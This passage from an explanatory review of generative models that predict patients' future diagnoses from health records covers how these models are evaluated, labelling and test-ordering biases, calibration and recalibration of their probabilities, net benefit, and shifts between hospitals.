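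ReClaim's main result depends on a second round of training, on labelled examples of the diseases themselves, so it is not zero-shot. After the first round, in which the model learned to predict the next event, as Curiosity does, its average AUC was only 0.618. The second round improved predictions for 98% of the diseases, whereas making the model twelve times larger had raised the average AUC by little more than 0.01. For predictions a year or more ahead, labelled examples improved accuracy far more than size did, at least in claims data. Curiosity has had no such second round and might gain from one.

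ReClaim was also less accurate the further ahead it predicted. Its average AUC fell from 0.81 for diagnoses one month away to 0.61 at five years, a much steeper drop than Delphi-2M's in UK Biobank.

At the other extreme, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a small model that uses almost nothing but blood tests. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues trained it on 2.8 million results from 3,905 patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) at a Munich hospital. It takes in the numerical values of 39 routine tests, rather than bands, over 10 to 30 days. It estimates the probability that doctors will newly record each of 162 diagnoses within the next two years, but doesn't generate possible futures. Most of these diagnoses are complications of cancer and its treatment.

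The AUC ranged from 0.65 for type 2 diabetes to 0.75 for fungal infections. When the researchers hid one test at a time, predictions of diabetes worsened most without glucose, and predictions of kidney disease worsened most without eGFR. This is reassuring because a doctor would have looked at the same tests.

They also built a simpler model for comparison, using decision trees and summaries of each test such as its latest value, range and slope. Across the 91 diagnoses with enough cases to compare, the average AUC was 0.734 for the main model and 0.710 for the simpler one. Nearly all of the difference came from rare complications. For diagnoses with 60 or more cases in the test data, the gap was 0.002. The slope and latest value would probably work just as well for a common problem like the slow fall in haemoglobin of the 63-year-old woman described earlier.

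Here too, diagnoses with similar AUCs had very different precision. The AUC was 0.73 for the spread of cancer to other parts of the body and 0.71 for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone-marrow disorders. Average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.48 for the first and 0.08 for the second, because cancer spread is common in these patients and myelodysplastic syndromes are rare. The result for myelodysplastic syndromes also rests on four patients, one of whom supplied nine of the 21 positive examples.

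### Predicting a diagnosis that doctors are already pursuing

Curiosity's test on liver, pancreatic and rheumatic disease, described earlier, comes closest to what most people would call diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues counted a disease as flagged if the model gave it a risk of at least 10%. For most of the 18 diseases, the model had flagged the correct disease in more than half of the patients by its final prediction, made at the start of the visit when the diagnosis first appeared. For most, it had flagged more than a quarter of the patients weeks earlier.

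In all nine groups of patients with liver, pancreatic or bile-duct disease, the model flagged the correct disease more often than any other. It flagged slow diseases such as cancer and chronic viral hepatitis early, but for acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly, the AUC was barely better than chance until the day of diagnosis. The model did worse on rheumatic diseases. It flagged most patients for osteoarthritis at some point, whatever they turned out to have, and in the eight rheumatic groups other than osteoarthritis, the correct disease ranked second at best.

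Every patient in this test eventually received one of the diagnoses on the list, which a doctor can't assume about a new patient. The test also doesn't show how often the model would flag pancreatic cancer in someone with indigestion. The conventional models did poorly here, but the team had trained them to pick out patients from a much wider population, not to tell similar diseases apart.

More fundamentally, the researchers did not test a doubt they raise themselves, which is whether the early flags came before doctors suspected anything or merely reflected a work-up, the tests and referrals doctors use to investigate a suspicion. A doctor who fears pancreatic cancer might order a scan and refer the patient to a specialist. Both could appear in the record weeks before the diagnosis, and a model trained on millions of such sequences would learn that the diagnosis tends to follow.

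In a similar case, Delphi-2M's estimate of a UK Biobank participant's pancreatic cancer risk rose 19-fold after a series of digestive diagnoses, just before doctors found the cancer at age 68. Those diagnoses may have been risk factors, or they may have been labels for the first symptoms of a tumour nobody had yet found. If they were symptoms, a warning could still save time, but only if it came well before the diagnostic scan.

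One way to separate the two is to discard diagnoses that come soon after the prediction. Lübberstedt and colleagues removed all those recorded within 90 days of the last blood test in the window. The AUC hardly changed for death, but it fell by 0.03 for myelodysplastic syndromes and by 0.06 for bacterial infections. It was lowest for type 2 diabetes, at 0.59. The drop for infections is partly a side effect of the method, which removes many patients with repeated infections. Even with a gap of 180 days, the model kept some ability to predict every group of diseases, so imminent diagnoses can't explain all of its accuracy. The same check would be easy to run on Curiosity's 18 diseases.

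### The right answer is a code

A gap in time doesn't help if the recorded diagnosis is wrong or late. In all these studies the label, the outcome treated as the right answer, is usually a code that someone entered for clinical or administrative reasons. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, note that a diabetes code is dated to when a doctor diagnosed the disease, not when it began. Payment rules can also influence which code a doctor chooses. They cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. A model trained on records from before and after that change would have learned a rise in depression that partly reflected the incentives.

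Even a fairly accurate set of codes can give misleading results. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) used records to select patients with pneumonia and compared the results with a carefully checked set of cases. The two roughly agreed, but errors in a minority of patients substantially changed the calculated death rate.

Lübberstedt and colleagues acknowledge that a code may record a condition the patient already had. They argue that such errors are largely unrelated to the blood results and therefore make their model look less accurate than it is. That is plausible for many diseases, but less convincing for those that doctors define by a blood result. Moderate chronic kidney disease, for example, means an eGFR below 60 for at least three months. A patient whose eGFR has been 55 for a year has the disease, even if no doctor has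 coded it. If the model predicts the disease and a doctor enters the code next spring, the evaluation counts this as a correct prediction of a new disease, although the patient already had it. Identifying such patients would be useful, but a simple rule applied to their eGFR results could do it.

For the 63-year-old woman, whose eGFR is 63, the invented 31% risk of moderate kidney disease would combine the chances that her kidneys get worse, that someone repeats the test, and that someone enters the code. A careful doctor would be more likely to repeat the test and enter the code, even if her kidneys were no worse.

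False alarms are just as hard to interpret. At its loosest setting, the Los Angeles model flagged 68% of people with no diagnosis of depression. (The paper gives identical figures for kidney disease, so one set may be an error.) Redekop and colleagues suggest that many of these people could have had undiagnosed depression. Some surely did, but the records can't show how many. The problem is worse in groups whose illnesses doctors tend to miss, because a model that misses the same cases will look accurate.

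### What an order says about a patient

The blood tests that a model uses to predict diagnosis codes also depend on what doctors do. Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients who attended two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006, and examined whether each of 272 laboratory tests could predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die within three years. For the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, they were less likely to.

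The timing of a test order predicted survival more accurately than the test result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test.

Agniel and colleagues give the example of the white-cell count, which doctors use to look for infection, among other things. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one at that hour. The patients with normal counts survived less often because doctors rarely test healthy people in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was in hospital explained only part of the difference.

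The study shows how much a model can learn about a patient from the timing of a test, without any biological information. But its models were deliberately simple, each built on a single test, so it doesn't show that timing would beat a full set of results or that a doctor could ignore those results.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in the amount of data recorded. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics at hospitals in New York. Anaesthetists grade patients by how ill they are, and patients in grade 4 had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in grade 1. *Identifying and Mitigating Biases in EHR Laboratory Tests* (Pivovarov, Albers and colleagues, 2014) argues that much of a test's information lies in the circumstances in which doctors order it.

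Curiosity receives a lot of this information through its tokens for tests, visits and gaps in time, and training to predict the next event rewards the model for using it.

Lübberstedt and colleagues tried to limit the effect by using only routine tests and filling in missing values with estimates, so that their model had no information about which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day. It still had the number of days with tests and the gaps between them. A model given only that information, and no blood results, reached an average AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so this model achieved almost two-thirds of the full model's improvement over chance.

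The researchers attribute more of the model's accuracy to the test values. When they shuffled which result belonged to which test, the full model's AUC fell to 0.57, so it clearly relied on the results. Testing frequency can also be predictive, since sick patients have worse results and more frequent tests, and either will identify many of the same people. Adding the blood results to a count of testing days raises the AUC from 0.649 to 0.734, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

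### The hospital-record effect

Delphi-2M receives no blood tests, but its predictions also reflect how its data were collected. UK Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals and the cancer and death registries, but not every source is available for every participant or period. Doctors diagnose 93% of sepsis cases in hospital, and Shmatko and colleagues found that the model predicts a sepsis rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate is on average about ten times as high.

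Some of this difference must be real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker on average. But missing data alone could produce a ratio just as large. Imagine two groups of 10,000 equally healthy people, in each of which 100 develop sepsis. The first group's hospital records reach the database, so all 100 cases appear. The second group's don't, so only the seven cases (7%) diagnosed elsewhere appear. The recorded rate is then about 14 times as high in the first group. The real situation is less clear-cut, because many people without a hospital record have never been admitted. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that at least some of these associations are artefacts of incomplete data.

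A person's predicted risk of sepsis could therefore jump because a database had added an old hospital record for a broken wrist, even though the person's health had not changed.

### Does it matter, if the prediction is right?

A good reply to all this is that a signal is useful if it predicts, wherever it comes from. Agniel and colleagues partly agree. They object to treating the effects of test ordering as noise, because the decision to order a test reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things missing from the coded record, such as how ill the patient looks. They argue that researchers should model these effects explicitly.

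For running a hospital, it largely doesn't matter whether a model has learned from illness or from doctors' behavior, as long as doctors keep ordering tests and admitting patients as they did before. A manager who wants to know how many patients will return within 30 days doesn't need to know whether illness or cautious doctors will bring them back. The readmission label is also reliable, because hospital records show readmissions directly. Curiosity's better performance on readmission is therefore more certain than its results on new disease. It also predicted the number of visits over the next year with smaller errors than the conventional models did.

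A model that relies on when doctors order tests can become less accurate when their habits change. If a hospital started to take routine blood samples from every inpatient at 4 am, the hour would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried, but a model trained on the old pattern would still give the patient a higher risk score. The model's own alerts could also change doctors' habits. An alert might lead a doctor to order more tests, which could raise the risk score again even if the patient's condition had not changed.

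The reply is also weak when the doctor reading the prediction supplied the signal behind it. A doctor who has just ordered a scan for suspected cancer learns little from a predicted risk that rose because of that order. A colleague who takes over the patient might learn more, particularly if nobody has followed up the scan. An AUC measures how well the model ranks patients against one another, not how much a prediction adds to what the doctor already knew.

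A model that relies on doctors' suspicions fails most seriously for patients whom nobody suspects of being ill, the people screening is meant to find. The 63-year-old woman has had a blood test once a year and no investigation of her bowel. If she has an early cancer there, her falling haemoglobin is the main clue. The model would find few signs of suspicion in her record and could give her a low risk. Her score would rise after a doctor noticed the fall and ordered a test of her iron stores, but by then she would need the model's help less. The model's average AUC could still be excellent, because most patients who receive a diagnosis have had a work-up first.

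A study could directly measure how well a model predicts disease, rather than diagnosis, by randomly choosing patients at each level of predicted risk, including the lowest, and giving them all the same examination for the disease. This would reveal undiagnosed cases among the apparent false alarms, and cases that both the doctors and the model had missed. Such a study would be expensive for a rare cancer but feasible for diabetes or kidney disease, where the examination is mostly a blood or urine test.

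## Can the stated probabilities be trusted?

Researchers have tested how well these models rank patients by risk far more often than they have tested whether the probabilities are accurate. Delphi-2M's predicted disease rates closely match the actual rates among UK Biobank participants, and Curiosity's forecasts of visits are off by about five percentage points or less on average. A language model's raw percentages can be much less accurate. In one test on hospital patients, the average predicted risk of death was twelve times the actual death rate, although the model ranked the patients very well. Adjusting the predictions with local data can correct most of an error like that.

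### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease and another 1,000 a 5% risk, but only 10% of the first group and 2.5% of the second develop it. Every prediction was twice as high as it should have been, yet the AUC is 0.66, the same as if the model had correctly predicted 10% and 2.5%. If doctors offer a preventive drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they will offer it to all 1,000 people in the first group, although their real risk is only 10%.

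The simplest check is overall calibration, which compares the average prediction (here 12.5%) with the overall frequency of the outcome (6.25%). It can miss many errors because overestimates for some patients cancel out underestimates for others. A calibration curve can reveal these errors by grouping patients by predicted risk and plotting the observed frequency in each group against the average prediction. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

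The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |mean prediction − observed frequency|

Here n_b is the number of patients in group b, N is the total number of patients, and the sum runs over all groups. In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2.5, or 6.25 percentage points.

The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are too spread out. Statisticians calculate it from log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. They fit the line

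log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

and b is the slope. The ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so that differences in predicted risk exaggerate the real differences between patients. The table compares the model above with a second one that makes the same predictions but is wrong in a different way.

| | Observed where the model predicted 20% | Observed where it predicted 5% | Error in the average prediction | Slope | ECE |
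|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high throughout | 10% | 2.5% | 6.25 points | 0.94 | 6.25 points |
| Too extreme | 15% | 10% | none | 0.30 | 5 points |

The first model's calibration slope is close to 1 even though all its predictions are double the true risk. The second model's average predicted risk is exactly right, but it predicts a 5% risk for half the patients when their true risk is 10%.

A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gave all 2,000 patients in the first row a risk of 6.25% would have an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5. A low ECE is easy to achieve when the outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have the outcome, a model that gives everyone a risk of zero has an ECE of one percentage point.

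### What researchers have checked in event models

There is a good reason to expect event models to be roughly calibrated, at least for the next event. As described earlier, training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. Suppose that a certain diagnosis comes next in 2% of similar histories. If the model gives it a probability q, the average penalty for distinguishing that diagnosis from everything else is

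−0.02 ln q − 0.98 ln(1 − q)

If the real frequency is 2%, the average log loss is 0.102 when the model predicts 1%, 0.149 when it predicts 10%, and lowest, at 0.098, when it predicts 2%. Training therefore pushes the model towards the real frequency. But a two-year simulation makes hundreds of these predictions in sequence, and each generated event becomes part of the input for the next. Small errors can build up, so someone still has to check the final probabilities.

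Shmatko and colleagues checked Delphi-2M's predicted rates in five-year age brackets, separately for men and women. For each disease, they used the model's predictions for everyone who developed it within a bracket, and predictions at a randomly chosen point in the same bracket for everyone else. They sorted these predictions into groups that each covered roughly a fivefold range of risk, starting at one in a million per year. The predicted rates closely matched the recorded rates. In their test on later diagnoses, they also compared predicted and observed rates for each tenth of the population.

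This is good evidence that the rates are the right size, from very rare diseases to common ones, but weaker evidence that any particular percentage is accurate. On a logarithmic axis from one in a million to one, doubling the risk covers only a twentieth of the length. A curve could therefore look close to the diagonal even if the model gave a 10% risk to people whose real risk was 5%. The comparison also relies on UK Biobank's own records, which have the gaps in hospital data described earlier.

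Waxler and colleagues measured the calibration of Curiosity's probabilities for visit counts. They simulated the next year 25 times for each of 20,000 patients and used the simulations to estimate the probability of, for example, no emergency visits, or three or more. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the largest version of Curiosity, in percentage points.

| Type of visit | None | Few | More | Most |
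|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office visits (0, 1–2, 3–5, 6 or more) | 4.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Emergency visits (0, 1, 2, 3 or more) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Hospital admissions (0, 1, 2, 3 or more) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The smallest error, 0.4 points for three or more admissions, is probably the least impressive, because so few people are admitted that often. The figures for office visits are more informative, and errors of four or five points seem acceptable for planning how many appointments a clinic will need. Some of the error must come from using only 25 simulations per patient.

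For disease, the team reported how well the model ranked patients but not how well its probabilities were calibrated. The test on liver, pancreatic and rheumatic disease can't establish calibration either, because it included only patients who eventually received one of the diagnoses.

Epic has since built a larger version of Curiosity, with 4.3 billion parameters. It takes in blood pressure and drug doses, which the earlier version left out, and sorts test values into 30 bands instead of ten, with finer divisions for extreme results. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) published calibration curves for the model's predictions of death in the month after admission to a hospice or hospital, and in the year after an outpatient visit. For each task they sampled 5,000 patients, including extra patients who had died so that the sample had at least 500 deaths where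 possible. They weighted the results to restore the real death rate. Without the weights, a well-calibrated model would have appeared to underestimate the risk badly.

Even these curves compare predictions only with recorded deaths. Nagarathnam and colleagues note that health records capture deaths in hospital consistently but can miss deaths at home. In a hypothetical case where the records contained only 80% of deaths in the year after an outpatient visit, a model that matched them perfectly would predict an 8% risk of death for patients whose real risk was 10%.

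For new diagnoses, such as heart failure and dementia, the team again describes tests of ranking but not of calibration, and says calibration still needs checking at individual hospitals. So if Curiosity gave the 63-year-old woman a 31% risk of moderate kidney disease, her doctor would have no published evidence that about 31 in 100 such patients are later diagnosed with it.

Nagarathnam and colleagues also want researchers to check how many simulated trajectories reach the end of the period, because those that stop early can affect calibration. Suppose 6 of 60 trajectories contain a disease and another 14 run out of tokens before the two years are up. The software discards those 14, divides 6 by 46 and returns a risk of 13%. The correct answer would be 10% if none of the discarded trajectories would have gone on to contain the disease, and 33% if all of them would have.

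### Where a language model's percentage comes from

Language models learn by reducing the same kind of penalty, but on text, so training pushes their probabilities towards how often words appear in writing. This is a poor guide to how often diseases occur in patients, because medical journals publish many reports of rare diseases and very few of ordinary iron deficiency. There are three common ways to get a percentage from a language model, and none is designed to give the probability of a disease.

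The most obvious way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Shmatko and colleagues did this when they compared Delphi-2M with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. They gave Llama a person's age, sex, lifestyle and past diagnoses, and asked for the probability of cardiovascular disease within five years. The prompt included a sample answer of 0.100 for another person. Llama answers by generating digits that plausibly follow the question, without counting any patients. The sample answer might well influence those digits.

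A second way is to use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens instead of its written answer. If the text so far is a description of a patient followed by "The final diagnosis is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to any diagnosis. However, one disease can have several names, so its probability is split between terms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Long names also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

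Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested scoring diagnoses by their perplexity, which partly corrects for length. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a diagnosis has two tokens, with probabilities of 10% and 50%, the geometric mean is 22% and the perplexity is 4.5. A lower perplexity means that the diagnosis was easier for the model to predict from the case description.

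One study used 392 published case reports and, for each, lists of up to ten possible diagnoses that three chatbots had generated in 2023. Doctors had already marked 823 of the suggested diagnoses as correct and 10,875 as incorrect. A small separate language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then calculated the perplexity of each diagnosis. The median was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped substantially, and the AUC was only 0.67.

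Within a single patient's list, the correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average for the incorrect ones about nine times out of ten. This comparison makes perplexity look more useful than it is, because a few very implausible suggestions can raise the average enormously. Perplexity did not reliably distinguish the correct diagnosis from the most plausible wrong one, which is the one a doctor would need help to exclude. Hirosawa and colleagues also warn that perplexity depends on how common a term is and whether its words already appear in the description. A larger model might do better, but common terms would still have an advantage unrelated to the patient.

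The third way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a chatbot names iron deficiency in 14 of 20 replies, one might call that a 70% probability. Curiosity's probabilities also come from counting, but it counts simulated trajectories and learned from what happened to patients. Counting a chatbot's replies only measures how much its answers vary. A chatbot that has misread a unit could give the same wrong answer all 20 times. The software also has a setting called temperature that controls how random the replies are, and lowering it would make them agree more even if nothing about the patient had changed.

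### Good confidence in exams, poor confidence about patients

The clearest evidence about real patients comes from MedJev, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) further trained a model derived from Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on hospital notes. MedJev uses token probabilities but avoids the problem of different names by using lettered answers. The user supplies a record and a question with options such as A for yes and B for no, and the software reads the probability of each letter without the model writing any text.

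On multiple-choice medical exam questions and published diagnostic puzzles, MedJev's confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2.8 and 6.3 points on three of the four sets. It was also more accurate when it was more confident, so a user could reasonably have set aside its low-confidence answers.

The team then tested it on patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital records described earlier. In one task, the model received up to a year of a patient's history, ending 24 hours after admission, and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. Its AUC was 0.926, slightly higher than that of a decision-tree model trained on local examples, though the difference was not statistically significant. But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died.

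The ECE was 28.6 points, exactly the gap between those two averages. The errors therefore hardly cancelled, so the model must have overestimated the risk in practically every group of patients, from the healthiest to the sickest. The table shows the results for all five yes-or-no tasks, before and after the team corrected the probabilities with local data.

| Outcome | Observed frequency | AUC | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) |
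|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| Stay longer than seven days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 19.1 | 2.7 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 27.2 | 2.4 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 14.7 | 4.1 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.742 | 8 | 5 |

It makes sense that the probabilities were more accurate on the exams, where the right answer is always among the options and the model only has to estimate whether it picked it. Predicting a death rate requires information about how often similar patients die in the same hospital, which a single patient's record doesn't contain. MedJev's training data included notes from the same hospital, so its probabilities could be even further off elsewhere.

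A single good calibration result can mean little, as other models in the study show. Without the extra training, Qwen3.5-9B was worse calibrated than MedJev for deaths, with an ECE of 42.6 points. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B had an ECE of only about two points on the same task without any correction, but this was probably luck. A model that tends to give low probabilities will look well calibrated whenever the outcome is rare. Qwen3.5-2B's AUC was just 0.711, and its ECE for admissions two hours after arrival was 38 points.

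### Correcting the probabilities with local data

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining the model. A hospital runs the model on past patients whose outcomes it knows, compares the predictions with what happened, and fits a simple formula that converts the predicted probabilities to better match how often the outcomes occurred.

The simplest method is intercept adjustment, which adds the same number to every patient's log-odds:

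corrected log-odds = a + log-odds

Adding a constant a to the log-odds of every prediction multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. For the model whose predictions were all too high, the best value of a is −0.79, which multiplies the odds by 0.45. A prediction of 20% becomes 10.2% and a prediction of 5% becomes 2.3%, both close to the observed 10% and 2.5%. The method suits a model that is wrong only because the outcome is rarer or more common at the hospital than in the data used to train it.

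It would do nothing for the model whose predictions were too extreme, because that model's average was already right. Platt scaling, which the MedJev team used for yes-or-no questions, adds a second number:

corrected log-odds = a + b × log-odds

With a = −1.32 and b = 0.30, predictions of 20% and 5% become 15% and 10%, as they should. As long as b is positive, the ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the AUC.

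Temperature scaling is mainly for questions with several possible answers. The software divides the model's raw score for each answer by a number T before converting the scores into probabilities. The probabilities move closer together if T is above 1 and further apart if it is below 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is Platt scaling with the intercept, a, fixed at zero, so a prediction of 50% never changes. That makes it a bad choice for MedJev's predictions of death. To lower a prediction of 31.2% to 2.6%, T would have to be 0.22, which would raise another patient's predicted risk from 60% to 87%.

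A correction fitted to one task may also worsen calibration on another. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature to one set of exam questions and applied it to diagnoses from published case reports, where the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 7.1 to 11.2 points.

The abstract of the MedJev paper suggests that 50 to 200 patients from a hospital were enough to reduce the ECE for deaths to 0.7 points, but the detailed results are less impressive. With 50 patients, it fell from 28.6 points to about three. That is a huge improvement, but a model that gave every patient a zero probability of dying in hospital would have an ECE of 2.6 points. With 200 patients, the ECE was between 1.4 and 6.4 points, depending on the task.

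The precision of an estimated death rate depends more on the number of deaths in the sample than on the number of patients. At a death rate of 2.6%, a random sample of 50 patients contains 1.3 deaths on average, and about a quarter of such samples contain none. A sample of 200 contains about five. With d deaths, the standard error is roughly 1/√d of the estimated rate, which is 45% for five deaths and 10% for 100. At this hospital, a sample would have to include about 3,800 patients to contain 100 deaths, but only about 500 to contain 100 readmissions, which are far more common.

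Even the corrected model's ECE of 0.7 points deserves some caution. For its multiple-choice questions, the MedJev team calculated the ECE from 15 groups of equal width, each covering almost seven percentage points of predicted probability. If it did the same for deaths, most patients would have ended up in the lowest group after correction. The ECE would then mostly show that the average predicted risk in that group was right, but not whether patients with a predicted risk of 1% died less often than those with a predicted risk of 5%. The high AUC suggests that they did, but a calibration curve with narrower groups at low risk would be better evidence.

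Recalibration can't improve how well a model ranks patients by risk. Two patients with the same score will get the same corrected probability, however different their real risks are. This is a particular problem for patients whose simulated trajectories never contain the disease, because recalibration can't separate those with a true risk of 0.1% from those with a true risk of 1%. A single correction for everyone may also leave the predicted risk too high in one group of patients and too low in another. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, recalibration will make the model match the errors.

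Sometimes it is better to use local data to train a conventional model than to recalibrate MedJev. For admissions predicted at triage, MedJev's AUC was 0.745 before and after recalibration. Decision trees trained on up to 1,000 local visits reached 0.809, with an ECE of about four points and no separate correction. They matched MedJev's AUC with about 200 visits. For deaths in hospital, neither of the two conventional models outperformed MedJev with up to 1,000 examples, so recalibrating MedJev would be more sensible.

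### From a probability to a decision

An ECE of five points might be harmless in one clinic and dangerous in another. It depends on whether the errors move patients across the threshold at which doctors act. Net benefit is a measure that takes the threshold into account:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of people treated who would have had the outcome, FP is the number treated who would not, N is the total number of patients, and t is the threshold. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight given to an unnecessary treatment relative to a necessary one. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 15% is in effect willing to treat 85 people unnecessarily to reach 15 who need it, so each unnecessary treatment counts as 15/85, or about 0.18, of a necessary one.

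The model that was too high throughout puts 1,000 of its 2,000 patients above that threshold, of whom 100 develop the disease and 900 do not. Its net benefit is

100/2,000 − (900/2,000) × 0.15/0.85 = −0.029

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the clinic would do better to ignore the model. If recalibration reduced the predictions to the true risks of 10% and 2.5%, no patient would cross the threshold, and the net benefit would rise to zero. The next table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients at lower thresholds, which would suit a cheaper or safer treatment.

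| Threshold | Original predictions | Corrected predictions | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23 | 31 | 23 |
| 8% | 11 | 11 | −19 |
| 15% | −29 | 0 | −103 |

At a threshold of 8%, the error makes no difference, because the first group is above the threshold and the second below it with or without correction. At 4%, the original predictions put every patient above the threshold, so using the model is no better than treating everyone. The AUC is 0.66 in all three rows. A hospital that knows the risk at which it would order a scan or prescribe a drug should therefore check the calibration around that risk first.

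The net benefit formula counts treating someone as a success whenever that person would have had the outcome without treatment. This is reasonable if the treatment is known to work about equally well for all such people, but neither net benefit nor calibration can show that it does.

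## What happens in another hospital, another laboratory or a later year?

A model usually ranks patients less well in a new hospital than in the one that supplied its training data, and its probabilities can be wrong even when its ranking is still good. The loss varies widely. Delphi-2M's average AUC was only 0.02 lower in Denmark than in Britain. The performance of Epic's first sepsis model for adults, which was not generative, ranged from worse than chance to good, depending on the hospital. Much depends on whether the new hospital has different patients, whether disease is more or less common there, and whether the same blood result means something different.

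### What can change between hospitals

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. Sometimes only the mix of patients differs. A cancer centre treats many people whose platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, have fallen below 20 billion per litre after chemotherapy. A count of 15 billion may carry the same risk of bleeding there as in a general hospital, but a model trained in the general hospital would have learned that risk from very few patients. Delphi-2M has this problem with old age because UK Biobank, which supplied its training data, has little follow-up beyond 80. Shmatko and colleagues say that the model is not reliable for those years.

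The prevalence of the disease can also differ. D-dimer is a fragment released when the body breaks down a blood clot, and doctors measure it when they suspect a clot in the lungs. Suppose 10% of the patients tested in an emergency department have a clot, but only 1% in a general practice do. Even if clots raise D-dimer by the same amount in both places, a patient in the general practice is much less likely to have a clot than an emergency patient with the same result.

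Finally, the relation between a result and a disease can change. People who live at high altitude have more haemoglobin because the air contains less oxygen. A haemoglobin of 12.3 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman at sea level, but in La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, it can mean anaemia. A model trained only on patients at sea level would miss that anaemia, however many patients its training data included.

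### Correcting for a different prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct the probabilities with a formula. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease D after a test result x:

P(D | x) = P(x | D) × P(D) / P(x)

It gives the probability of not having the disease in the same way. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(x) and leaves the odds:

odds after the result = [P(x | D) / P(x | no D)] × odds before the result

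The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how much more often the result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. The odds before the result depend only on prevalence. To move a prediction from a place with prevalence π₁ to one with prevalence π₂, the hospital therefore replaces the old starting odds with the new ones:

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

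Suppose a model learned from data with a prevalence of 10% and is used where the prevalence is 1%. If it predicts a 50% risk for a patient, the predicted odds are 1. The starting odds were 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, in the training data and are 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, in the new setting. The corrected odds are 1 × (1/99) ÷ (1/9), or 1/11, which is a probability of 8.3%. The table applies the formula to other predictions.

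| Prediction learned at 10% prevalence | Corrected for 1% | Corrected for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 30% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 79% |
| 90% | 45% | 97% |

This is the intercept adjustment described earlier, with a constant of −2.40 for the move from 10% to 1% prevalence. Here, the hospital calculates the constant from the two prevalences instead of fitting it to its own patients' outcomes.

The formula assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in both places, meaning that people with the disease have the same spread of results in both, and so do people without it. This assumption is often wrong. Patients with clots in general practice may have smaller clots and lower D-dimer, while hospital patients without clots often have raised D-dimer from an infection or recent surgery.

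The correction can also count the same difference twice. Imagine a model trained on equal numbers of people over and under 65, with a risk of 20% in the older group and 2% in the younger, so that the overall prevalence is 11%. A clinic that sees only people under 65 would have a prevalence of 2%. The model uses age, so it already correctly gives these patients a risk of 2%. Correcting for the lower prevalence would reduce it to 0.3%. A hospital should therefore check whether the average prediction differs from the local frequency before applying the formula.

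### Why the same patient can look different to a model

Two laboratories can report different numbers for the same blood sample. For example, manufacturers use different antibodies to measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, so doctors can't directly compare results from different companies' analysers. Handling can also change a result. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and if a sample spends hours in a van, they can leak enough of it to produce a high result in a healthy person.

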